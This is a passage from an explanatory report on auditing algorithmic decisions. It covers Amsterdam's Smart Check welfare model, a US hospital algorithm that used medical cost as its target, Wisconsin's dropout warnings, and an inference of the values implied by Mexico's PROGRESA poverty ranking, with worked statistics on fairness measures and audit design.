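| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

On the second measure, the model looks unfair to Dutch applicants, and on the other three it looks unfair to non-Dutch ones. The city chose the third because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That was reasonable, but equalising this measure would still leave innocent non-Dutch applicants more likely to be flagged than innocent Dutch ones. These figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, compared with 40% of the others. If the model wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, it would flag 34% of the innocent non-Dutch applicants and 26% of the innocent Dutch ones. No adjustment could have equalised all four measures while the groups differed in this way.

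The city gave this first model something close to a silent run on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they tended to err in the opposite direction, against Dutch people and women.

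The data scientists then reweighted the training data. Among past applicants who had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. They did the reverse among applicants who had not deserved it. After they retrained the model, the gap on the city's chosen measure almost disappeared. However, Lighthouse Reports found that the gap on the second measure grew, and so did a gap the city had not looked at, between parents and other applicants.

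The model now seemed ready. *Researchworthiness*, the city's own entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, claimed that Smart Check was better than staff at choosing whom to investigate and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. In mid-2023 the city used it on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. It was also now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

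Lighthouse Reports suggests that investigations rose because the cut-off for the model's score was probably too low. The model was trained on data in which more than half of the cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the cut-off. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

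A pilot of this size could therefore not settle whether the model discriminated against women. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the reporters that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, and he wanted about another year to refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because he would have found it hard to justify a biased algorithm. The city had set two tests, whether the model was unbiased and whether it beat caseworkers, but reporters describe both as questions, not numerical limits. A written numerical limit, with a sample large enough to check it, would have left less room for dispute.

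Even so, stopping was the right decision on the evidence the city had. The model had failed at its main purpose, reducing investigations, and that failure did not depend on a disputed measure of fairness. The pilot exposed a limited number of applicants to wrongful investigations before the city noticed the problem. The city estimated that the Smart Check project, begun in 2019, had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. After stopping it, Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose own bias the city had measured.

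### Why a passed test can still mislead

Like any accuracy test, a replay cannot reveal errors in the records it uses. The Pulitzer Center quotes Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, who warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to associate that group with more fraud. Asking experts to re-examine cases, as Amsterdam did, partly solves this problem. They should also examine a random sample of cases the model did not flag, because flagged cases alone cannot show what it missed.

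People also behave differently once an algorithm affects them. For its simulation, Ofqual estimated teachers' generosity from studies of earlier years, when teachers' predictions did not determine final results. In 2020, teachers knew their grades would count. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day.

Other effects build up only after launch. In *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity*, Nakagomi (2026) describes how a system's outputs can shape who receives a service and models can then learn from the resulting data, so a small initial disadvantage may grow with each round. Nakagomi criticises the official assessments introduced by the EU and Canada for looking at systems mostly before or at launch. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts goes further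 and argues that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. That seems too strong as a general rule, since Amsterdam found its first model's bias without harming anyone, but the city's experience with its second model supports her.

The people who set the criteria often judge the results as well. Ofqual drafted the aims, chose the accuracy measures, ran the tests with the exam boards and announced that the process was sound. Amsterdam was more open. When Lighthouse Reports asked for its code, the city handed it over at once, and later ran the reporters' tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. The reporters still had to trust the city, which could have returned false figures and could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. But they found the disadvantage to parents, which nobody at the city had looked for.

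Amsterdam listened less to the people its algorithm would screen. It consulted the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included benefit recipients and their advocates, and removed some variables at its request. In March 2022, the committee nevertheless asked the city to abandon the project. It argued that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. No bias test could have settled this objection, because it concerned the algorithm's purpose. De Koning doubted that the committee would have agreed to any version of the project, and giving the committee a veto might have left the caseworkers' bias unchallenged. But the committee could have helped decide, before the pilot, how many innocent people the city could investigate before it had to stop.

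## Auditing outcomes after deployment

Amsterdam discovered its second model's faults within months because investigators looked into the applications it flagged and the city compared the results with what it had wanted. This was an outcome audit, which evaluates an algorithm after it has been used by comparing its results with a measure of the intended value as well as the target variable. Without such an audit, an algorithm can run for years on the wrong target while its accuracy figures look excellent.

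An auditor can examine an algorithm that is already in use in six steps:

1. Recover the stated purpose. The staff who use the scores can explain what they decide with them and what those decisions should achieve.
2. Find the actual target variable. In an example from the playbook by Obermeyer and colleagues, a team leader describes a tool as a "risk engine". The auditor has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that it predicts next year's medical costs.
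3. Obtain a measure of the construct that does not depend on the target variable.
4. Compare people with equal scores. If a score means the same thing for everyone, people from different groups who share a score should have the same average need.
5. Trace any gap to its cause, which may be the target, the prediction or what staff do with the scores.
6. Test a replacement target on the same records, and check whom it would select.

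### Equal scores, unequal health

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) took all of these steps with a commercial algorithm that a large US academic hospital used to choose patients for an extra-care programme. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. Each patient received a new score every year, which gave 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients.

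The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them. The algorithm's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs, but it was trained to predict total medical costs in the coming year. To measure health independently, the researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the hospital's medical records and looked at test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

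The programme could have distorted this measure. If nurses' visits had improved the health of high scorers during the year, the algorithm would have seemed to overestimate their needs. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

They then tested whether

E[*H* | *R*, Black] = E[*H* | *R*, White],

where *H* is health, *R* is the score and E is the average among people with that score. It was not. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The difference in blood sugar alone would imply a 30% difference in mortality, according to earlier research that the team used.

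Black patients were sicker than White patients, with 1.9 chronic conditions on average compared with 1.2, and the algorithm's scores reflected only part of that difference. An auditor who compared only the groups' shares of the sample and of high scorers might have wrongly concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients, who made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those scoring above the 97th percentile.

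To see how the gap affected access to the programme, the researchers simulated swapping patients across the cut-off at the 97th percentile. They replaced a White patient above it with a Black patient below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and stopped when the next pair were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure is a measure of the gap, not a forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve. The simulation used patients' actual conditions during the year, which nobody can know when the algorithm assigns the scores. It also never gave a place to a very sick White patient below the cut-off.

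### Finding the cause

A gap like this could come from poor prediction, so the researchers checked how accurately the algorithm predicted costs, its target. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur costs of $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. Among the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, which ruled out poor prediction as the main cause.

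Next, the researchers compared the costs of equally ill patients and traced the fault to the algorithm's target. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less after controlling for specific illnesses. Black patients' costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis.

All the patients were insured, so lack of insurance does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons, including transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients with a Black doctor took up significantly more of the preventive care recommended to them.

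*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a target. That is plausible if the check covers the whole population, since sicker people cost more on average. Comparing groups at the same level of illness would have revealed the problem.

Inputs can cause similar problems. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injuries all predicted strokes. These have little to do with strokes, but they all identify people who use a lot of health care. Auditors should therefore check which inputs raise scores, even if they are satisfied with the target.

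### Three targets and a second opinion

The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third how many chronic conditions would flare up. The researchers tested each model on patients who were not in its training data. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

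| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubles the share of selected patients who are Black. A hospital that mainly wants to prevent emergencies would lose almost nothing from the change, because the selected patients account for 18.2% of avoidable costs instead of 18.7%. It would do better still by predicting avoidable costs. Each model does best on the outcome it learned to predict, so the table can't show which target is best, which depends on what the hospital wants the programme to achieve.

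Doctors had the final say over most enrolments, but their decisions corrected the scores only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Drawing the same number of patients at random from each score level would have made the share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each level would have made it 26.9%.

The researchers took their results to the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The two teams then replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

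That improvement came from rescoring past records. It is good evidence that the new scores match need better, but not that any patient became healthier. Health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most from extra care, but the Camden trial gives a reason to doubt this assumption.

The detailed findings also come from one hospital and are more than a decade old. The manufacturer's check is the best evidence that the findings apply elsewhere, and Obermeyer and his co-authors wrote in their playbook that they had since replicated the study in other settings. Gulamali and colleagues found the same fault in total costs using a different statistical method. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues re-analysed a synthetic copy of the original hospital's records, so their work supports the argument about targets but cannot show how large the gap is in other hospitals today.

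### How many people an audit needs

Most organisations have far fewer records than that hospital. To detect a gap of δ between two equally large groups, an audit needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

people in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of the measure among people with similar scores. The 1.96 comes from using a 5% significance test. The 0.84 gives the audit 80% power, which means that it would detect a real gap of this size four times in five. If the number of chronic conditions has a standard deviation of 3, the formula gives these sizes:

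| Gap in chronic conditions | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 2 | 36 |
| 1 | 142 |
| 0.5 | 565 |
| 0.25 | 2,258 |

Detecting a gap half as large requires four times as many people. They must all have similar scores, so an audit of one cut-off can use only a small part of an organisation's records. In the 2019 data, each percentile of scores contained about 1,000 patient-years. If 17.7% of the patient-years near the top belonged to Black patients, that is roughly 180, which is enough to detect a gap of 1.

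A hospital a tenth of that size would have about 18 Black patients and 82 White patients in the same percentile, and only about a one in four chance of detecting a gap of 1. If its audit measured a gap of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1.2 to 1.8, so a gap as large as the 2019 study's would still be quite possible. The hospital should publish the interval, because "no significant difference" would sound as if the audit had found no problem.

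A small organisation can get more from its data by including everyone above, say, the 90th percentile and adjusting for the remaining differences in score. It can also make up for a small minority group by using a larger comparison group. For example, 78 Black patients and 780 White patients would be enough to detect a gap of 1. Adding more years of data helps less than it seems to, because two records of the same patient contain less information than one record each of two patients. Obermeyer and colleagues allowed for this in their confidence intervals.

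### People whose outcomes nobody sees

The hospital had medical records for patients whether or not they joined the programme. Many auditors, however, have outcomes only for the people an algorithm or its users selected, which is called the selective labels problem.

Suppose a court audits one of the tools that Liu and colleagues describe, which estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. These invented figures show how many defendants missed a court date:

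| Score | Defendants | Released | Missed a court date | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 4% | 84% |
| Low risk | 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 9% | 19% |

Among released defendants, 20% of those the tool scored high missed a court date, compared with 10% of those it scored low. These records alone cannot show that high scorers are more likely to miss court, because judges jailed another 800 high scorers who might have behaved differently if released. The rate for all high scorers could be anywhere from 4%, if all 800 would have come to court, to 84%, if none would have.

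Differences between judges can narrow the range. If the court assigns cases at random, each judge sees similar defendants. Suppose the most lenient judges release 600 out of every 1,000 high-scoring defendants, and 150 of them miss a court date. The true rate must then be between 15% and 55%. This range is still wide, but it requires no assumptions about how judges choose whom to release.

Organisations whose decisions are easier to reverse can collect the missing outcomes themselves. If a welfare office investigates 60 randomly chosen applications that its algorithm passed and finds no problems, the rate of problems among all passed applications is probably below 5%. These investigations burden both the office and the applicants, nearly all of whom will have done nothing wrong.

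Even the hospital's records may have had a mild form of this problem. They show a chronic condition only after a doctor has diagnosed it, and Black patients averaged 4.31 outpatient visits a year, compared with 4.94 for White patients, despite being sicker. Some of their conditions may therefore have gone undiagnosed, in which case the real gap was larger than the measured one.

A single audit also can't detect the feedback that builds up if developers retrain the model on the low costs of patients who missed out on the programme. Nakagomi therefore recommends repeating the comparison at every model update and setting limits in advance that trigger a new assessment.

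### Wisconsin's accurate warnings

An auditor who has outcomes for everyone can confirm that the scores are right and still not know whether using them helped anybody. In 2012, for example, Wisconsin began giving schools a score for each middle-school pupil, estimating the chance that the pupil would finish high school on time. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)* describes the purpose as helping schools intervene early to keep pupils from dropping out, as about 6,000 a year were doing.

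*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the risk scores and later graduation of about 215,000 pupils. The system ranked them well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk.

The scores underestimated nearly every pupil's chance of graduating, especially for White pupils. Among pupils who actually had an 80% chance of graduating, White pupils scored around 35 out of 100 and non-White pupils around 60. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would have reached these White pupils sooner, although both groups were equally likely to graduate. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether this widened the gap in graduation rates.

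The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off, to estimate whether the labels helped pupils. The system added a margin of error, usually about 3 points, to each score and gave a high-risk label if the total was below 78.5. With a 3-point margin, a pupil who scored 75.4 was labelled high-risk and one who scored 75.6 was labelled moderate-risk. Such pupils should be alike in everything else, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off would be an effect of the label.

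The researchers included only pupils within one point of the cut-off, in districts that had looked at the scores at least once a year. They fitted a straight line to graduation rates on each side of the cut-off and measured the gap between the two lines at that point.

| Change of label | Pupils near the cut-off | Estimated change in graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| From low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 percentage points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
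| From moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 percentage points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

A gain of 4.8 points would be valuable, since it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect or a slightly harmful one. The interval for high-risk labels implies a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the study could reliably detect only an effect of nearly 10 points or more, despite starting with 215,000 pupils.

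The system could also have helped pupils without producing a jump at the cut-off. The department told schools on its *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page that they could set their own threshold. A counsellor who looked at the scores and not the labels would have treated pupils with scores of 75.4 and 75.6 alike. The estimate is also weak evidence about pupils with scores of 30, who may have gained more or less than those near the cut-off. Perdomo and colleagues also tested for effects that did not depend on the labels, and again could not rule out an effect of zero.

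They then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about the pupil's school and district. Each model listed the 11% of pupils it ranked as most at risk. On-time graduation rates were 61% for pupils on the first list and 68% for those on the second. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so each list would contain about 7,150. Help that raised each listed pupil's chance of graduating on time by five percentage points would produce about 360 more on-time graduates whichever list the state used.

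This depends on the help working equally well for both groups, which nobody has tested. The school-based list would also miss struggling pupils in successful districts. Its advantage is that the state could respond with smaller classes or better buildings, not only with help for individuals. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news organisation that covers technology, that such a system would be a much more practical way to improve graduation. (The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction stopped providing the individual scores in October 2023 while it considered other tools.)

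### Choosing a comparison

Auditors can estimate an algorithm's effect in several ways, and each depends on a different assumption.

| Design | Comparison | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | People or places that a lottery assigns to use the algorithm or not | One group's treatment does not affect the other group. |
| Cut-off comparison | People just above and just below a threshold | Nothing else changes at the threshold, and nobody can adjust scores to cross it. |
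| Before-and-after comparison | The same organisation before and after launch | Nothing else that affects the outcome changed at the same time. |

Randomised trials need the weakest assumptions. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year trial at Georgia State University, in which an advising programme that used student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. This is strong evidence for the programme as a whole, but the programme combined predictions with advice. To learn what the predictions contributed, a university would have to give two groups the same amount of advice but choose which students receive it differently, for example by using the predictions in one group and advisers' judgement in the other.

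Perdomo and colleagues also describe a trial of early warning systems in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in the schools that had adopted a system, but other outcomes were no better, and the schools had struggled to implement the systems. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the same trial also reduced course failures. A year is too short to find out whether more pupils graduate.

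The number of schools in a trial matters more than the number of pupils. Detecting a rise in graduation from 80% to 85% would take about 1,800 pupils if a lottery assigned them individually. But counsellors can't easily ignore a warning about one pupil and act on a warning about another, so researchers usually assign whole schools. Because pupils at the same school tend to have similar outcomes, each additional pupil adds less information. With 100 pupils per school and a correlation of 0.05 between schoolmates, the trial would need about six times as many pupils (1 + 99 × 0.05), from more than 100 schools.

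A cut-off comparison suits an algorithm that is already running, because nobody has to change how it works. Its main drawback is lower precision. If a lottery had assigned the labels to Wisconsin's 1,888 pupils, the standard error would have been about half as large. The cut-off design has to estimate the values at the ends of two sloping fitted lines, where the lines are least certain.

Before-and-after comparisons are the easiest way to audit outcomes, but also the easiest to get wrong. In 2017 New Jersey replaced much of its judges' discretion over bail with an algorithmic risk assessment, and pretrial detention has since fallen by 67%. Liu and colleagues warn that it is hard to separate the effects of such tools from those of wider reforms by prosecutors. They also mention a hospital system for detecting sepsis that seemed to reduce deaths in a before-and-after comparison, but other changes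 may have contributed to that reduction too. It helps to compare the results with those of a similar place that did not use the tool. If detention in such a state had fallen by 50% over the same period, most of New Jersey's fall would probably have happened anyway.

An organisation with too few places can run a small trial without leaving any of them unfilled. The council with 100 new boilers could give 50 to the applicants at the top of its list, then draw lots for the rest among those ranked from 51 to 150. Some homes ranked in the 130s would get a boiler while some ranked in the 60s would not, which is easier to justify if their scores are close. The following winter, staff would ask all 100 households in the draw whether they had suffered badly from cold. If a new boiler cuts the share who had from 50% to 20%, 36 households with a new boiler and 36 without are enough to detect the difference.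 If it cuts the share only to 40%, the council would need nearly 400 in each group, and would have to pool its results with those of other councils.

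## Inferring the values that decisions imply

The council's lottery for new boilers would show roughly how much a boiler helps the households in the draw. The council could then compare those benefits with its ranking to work out whose comfort the ranking gives more weight. This is a reverse audit, which infers the values that would justify an organisation's choices from whom it chose and how much each person gained, instead of checking results against an intended value as audits usually do.

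Suppose a new boiler would spare household A 10 cold days a winter and household B 20. If the council ranks A first, it passes up 20 warm days for B to get 10 for A. That makes sense only if A's welfare weight, the value the council places on a warm day for A, is at least twice B's. Ranking B first implies only that B's weight is at least half of A's, since 20 × ½ = 10. The council may value B more than A, the same as A, or as little as half as much. A household can therefore rank first because the council favours it or because it gains the most.

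### Turning a ranking into weights

Comparing more households narrows the range. Suppose a boiler would spare a pensioner 10 cold days, one younger tenant 15 and another younger tenant 18. If the council ranks the pensioner above the first tenant but below the second, a pensioner's weight must be between 1.5 and 1.8 times a younger tenant's.

This works only if the two younger tenants have the same weight. Perhaps one of them would gain more because her flat has thinner walls. If the council cares about cold days but not about walls as such, the two tenants matter equally to it but gain different amounts, which makes them useful to compare. If the council also gives extra weight to people in thin-walled flats, we can no longer infer from the ranking how much extra weight it gives to pensioners. Economists use the term "exclusion restriction" for the assumption that the walls affect only a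 tenant's benefit and not her weight.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, turned this reasoning into a statistical method. They write the value of helping household *i* as

Δ*S*ᵢ = *w*(*x*ᵢ) · (*b*₁Δ*v*ᵢ₁ + *b*₂Δ*v*ᵢ₂ + … + *a*).

Here Δ*v*ᵢ₁ is the programme's effect on one of that household's outcomes, such as health, and *b*₁ is how much that outcome counts. The constant *a* is the value of giving a household the programme regardless of its measured effects. The welfare weight *w* depends on the household's characteristics *x*ᵢ, such as its income.

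The researchers first estimate the effects, ideally from a randomised trial. They then look for the weights that best explain the ranking. Real rankings contain mistakes, so their model treats the order as partly random. The probability that household *i* comes next, out of all the households not yet placed, is

exp(Δ*S*ᵢ) / Σ exp(Δ*S*),

where the sum covers all those households, including *i*. For example, if three households have values of 2, 1 and 0, the first place goes to the household with 2 about 67% of the time. The household with 1 then beats the household with 0 about 73% of the time, so the model gives this whole order a probability of 49%. A computer tries different values of *w*, *b* and *a* until the order that officials actually used is as probable as possible.

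Economists have long asked what values a government's tax decisions imply. Suppose giving a poor family $1 costs high earners $1.50, because the tax that funds it also discourages them from working. A government that does this must value a dollar for the poor family at least 1.5 times as much as a dollar for the high earners. Björkegren and colleagues explain that this research, known as inverse-optimum taxation, usually considers one characteristic (income before tax) and one outcome (spending after tax). Their method allows several of each.

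Computer scientists use inverse reinforcement learning to infer an objective from behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes a group whose joint choices maximise the sum of its members' utilities, weighted by each member's bargaining power or relative importance. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) suggests checking whether a prediction algorithm achieves its goals by asking which welfare function it is maximising, even when its developers have already specified one.

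### Mexico's poverty score

Mexico's government launched PROGRESA in 1997 to give cash to poor families in poor villages. Payments averaged 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time, and families had to attend regular medical visits, send their children to school, or both. Officials ranked households in each village by a poverty score. To build the score, they classified households as poor or not poor by income per person, then found a formula that approximated this classification from facts such as housing materials, occupation and indigenous language.

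The launch was also a trial in 506 villages. The government randomly chose 320 of them to start in summer 1998, and the other 186 waited until 2000. Björkegren and colleagues studied 7,767 households that had at least one child aged five or under and another aged 6 to 16. They estimated that the programme raised spending per person by about 16% on average and reduced sickness by 0.165 days per young child. It had almost no average effect on missed school days. Spending rose more in Indigenous households than in others.

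For the exclusion restriction, the researchers used details of each household's make-up, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 or men aged 55 and over. They assumed these details affected how much a household gained but not how much its welfare counted.

The table compares the ranking with the welfare weights that would justify it. The last column shows the weights the researchers obtained from a 2023 survey of 429 Mexican residents.

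| Characteristic of the household | Effect on priority in 1999 | Implied welfare weight in 1999 | Residents' welfare weight in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.606 | −0.174 | 0.065 |
| Income (log) | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.071 |
| Each extra member | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.015 |
| Each extra year of the head's age | −0.020 | −0.016 | 0.004 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.065 |

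All these figures are on a logarithmic scale, where zero means no difference. The 0.606 means that being indigenous multiplied a household's priority by about 1.8. In the model, this higher priority is explained by larger benefits, though the figure alone could be mistaken for evidence of ethnic favouritism. The model even implies that an indigenous household's welfare counted for about 16% less than that of a similar non-indigenous one (95% confidence interval −0.225 to −0.042, or 20% to 4% less).

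Adjusting for benefits changed the other figures less. The ranking still implies extra weight for poorer and larger households, and about half as much weight for households whose head had finished middle school.

### What the ranking implies about outcomes

The weights on outcomes are harder to interpret, because families decide how to spend the cash. If officials trusted those decisions completely, they would value the money a family received and give no extra weight to how the family spent it. In the model, any extra weight on spending therefore measures how much more the policy values that spending than the family does.

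Björkegren and colleagues estimated a weight of 6.07 (4.04 to 7.19) on log spending per person, relative to a value of 1 for providing the programme at all. Multiplying the weights by the average effects attributes about 45% of the programme's implied value to its effect on spending, 55% to simply handing over the money, and less than 1% to health and schooling. The weight was −0.48 (−1.33 to −0.03) on each missed school day and −0.05 (−0.52 to 0.56) on each sick day. The researchers write that both intervals include zero, but in their table the schooling interval narrowly excludes it. The sickness interval is so wide that the decisions could still reflect a real concern for children's health.

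The researchers conclude that the policy was paternalistic, meaning that it valued outcomes differently from the families themselves. *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a summary of their work, suggests a possible reason. Designers who worried that parents spent too little on their children might direct money to households that would spend more of it.

Björkegren and colleagues' statistical test strongly rejects the alternative, but it only rules out chance. The poverty score was meant to find poor households. If the neediest households also increased their spending most, and the recorded characteristics did not fully capture need, a concern for need could appear in the model as a concern about spending. They describe this problem, which makes the finding of paternalism much less certain than the test suggests.

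### Comparing the ranking with residents' values

The 2023 survey asked residents to choose between giving money to one household and giving a different sum to another. The sums varied down a list, and where a person switched showed how much more weight they gave to one household's welfare. A person who is indifferent between 100 pesos for an indigenous household and 107 for an otherwise similar non-indigenous one gives the indigenous household about 7% more weight, which is roughly what the survey found. Unlike the comparisons between kidney patients, these choices involve amounts, so they measure the size of a preference as well as its direction.

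The residents' values seem to differ from the policy's more than Björkegren and colleagues suggest when they describe the two as broadly similar apart from the weight on indigenous households. Residents wanted poorer and larger households to have priority, but less strongly than the ranking implies. They reduced the weight of households with an educated head by about 6%, whereas the ranking implies a reduction of about half. They also gave children's sickness more weight than the ranking did. The ranking dates from the 1990s and residents answered in 2023, so some of the differences may reflect changes in Mexico in between.

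The researchers also ran the model forwards, to find out whom other values would have selected. They kept the number of recipients the same and used the estimated effects to predict the average results:

| Values behind the ranking | Effect of being indigenous on priority | Spending per person, compared with the actual ranking | Missed school days per child per month | Sick days per young child per month |
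|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual ranking | 0.606 | – | 0.169 | 0.645 |
| Residents' values | 2.289 | +1.4% | 0.162 | 0.634 |
| Equal weight for every household | 1.987 | +1.6% | 0.169 | 0.649 |
| Only spending matters | 2.372 | +1.6% | 0.172 | 0.651 |
| Only schooling matters | −0.114 | −0.5% | 0.146 | 0.641 |
| Only health matters | −0.023 | −0.9% | 0.172 | 0.600 |

The last three rows keep the implied welfare weights and change only which outcome counts. An official who cared only about schooling could have reduced missed school days by about 14%, but would have had to prioritise richer households, which is at odds with the purpose of an anti-poverty programme. One who cared only about health would have cut sick days by 7% and lowered spending slightly.

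A ranking based on residents' values produces better averages than the actual ranking on all three outcomes. This does not prove the actual ranking was a mistake, because the averages count every household equally, while the actual ranking implies that some should count for more. The differences are also small, probably because about 86% of households in the sample were eligible, so most would receive the money under any of these rankings.

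### How certain is the result for indigenous households?

The researchers have paid the most attention to the weight on indigenous households, which went from higher to lower than that of other households as they revised their work. Their first draft, *(Machine) Learning what Policymakers Value* (2021), concluded that the programme gave indigenous households extra weight, enough to raise them 13.3 percentiles in the ranking on average. In that draft, they used a different formula for the weights and found that younger and wealthier households benefited most. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) reported that indigenous households received 11.7% less weight than other households.

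The 2025 version includes many checks. The main results hardly changed when the researchers estimated the effects with a more flexible machine-learning method, or when they corrected for errors in those estimates. But the weight on indigenous households became positive when they measured spending in pesos instead of logarithms, or when they used only whether a household was eligible and ignored its exact rank.

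The weights inferred from a ranking depend on whether gains are measured in pesos or logarithms. Suppose a transfer would raise one household's monthly spending from 100 pesos per person to 120, and another's from 300 to 330, and officials rank the poorer household first. Measured in pesos, the poorer household gains 20 and the other gains 30, so the poorer household's weight must be at least 1.5 times the other's. Measured in logarithms, which treat equal percentage increases as equal gains, the gains are 0.18 and 0.10, so its weight could be as low as about half the other's. The decision looks like favouritism if an extra peso is worth the same to everyone, but not if it is worth more to the poor. Logarithms are a reasonable choice, and the researchers cite evidence from Mexico that is consistent with them, but the ranking can't show which measure is right.

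The checks support a more cautious conclusion than the −0.174 figure does. Indigenous households' larger benefits explain much of the priority they received, so the ranking alone exaggerates how far the programme favoured them. It remains uncertain whether the programme gave their welfare slightly more or slightly less weight than other people's.

A reverse audit can also fail because the benefits hardly vary. If a programme helped every household equally, an auditor could not use the ranking to separate the weight on households from the weight on outcomes. If households that gained more spending always gained more health too, an auditor could estimate whose welfare counted but not which outcome did. Björkegren and colleagues point out in their 2021 draft that large standard errors would reveal this lack of information. However, a wrong assumption about which characteristics matter can produce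 a precise but misleading answer.

### Implied values and actual motives

These weights don't show what Mexican officials were thinking. The officials designed the score to identify poor households, before the trial that measured the benefits. Björkegren and colleagues therefore say only that the ranking is consistent with certain values. They also changed "Policymakers" in the title of their first draft to "Policies" in the next.

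Implied values may differ from actual ones because officials are wrong about the benefits. If the council thought a boiler would spare household A 30 cold days when the true figure was 10, it might rank A above B even though it valued the two households equally. The researchers reply that officials who see the implied weights can correct the policy. This is a good reply if the purpose is to improve the ranking, but it would be unfair to use the weights to accuse the council of favouritism.

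Unmeasured outcomes cause a similar problem, because the method assumes that an outcome outside the model either did not change or did not matter. If the council ranked A first because the cold would put someone there in hospital, an auditor who counts only cold days will wrongly infer that the council values A's comfort more. Björkegren and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with different sets of outcomes, although this can only include outcomes that someone recorded. Their results were similar whenever they included spending, but without it the implied weights were close to the raw ranking. They also suggest that a fuller analysis could include long-term investment, which some families may have chosen over immediate spending.

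Leaving out a characteristic can hide a bias. If officials discriminate by race and the auditor's model includes income but not race, the discrimination may look like a preference about income. The researchers compare this to ordinary regression, which also gives the best description available from the variables in it. They advise including the characteristics that officials openly want to use and any that people suspect of causing unfair treatment. But if two characteristics nearly always occur together, including both will make their weights imprecise.

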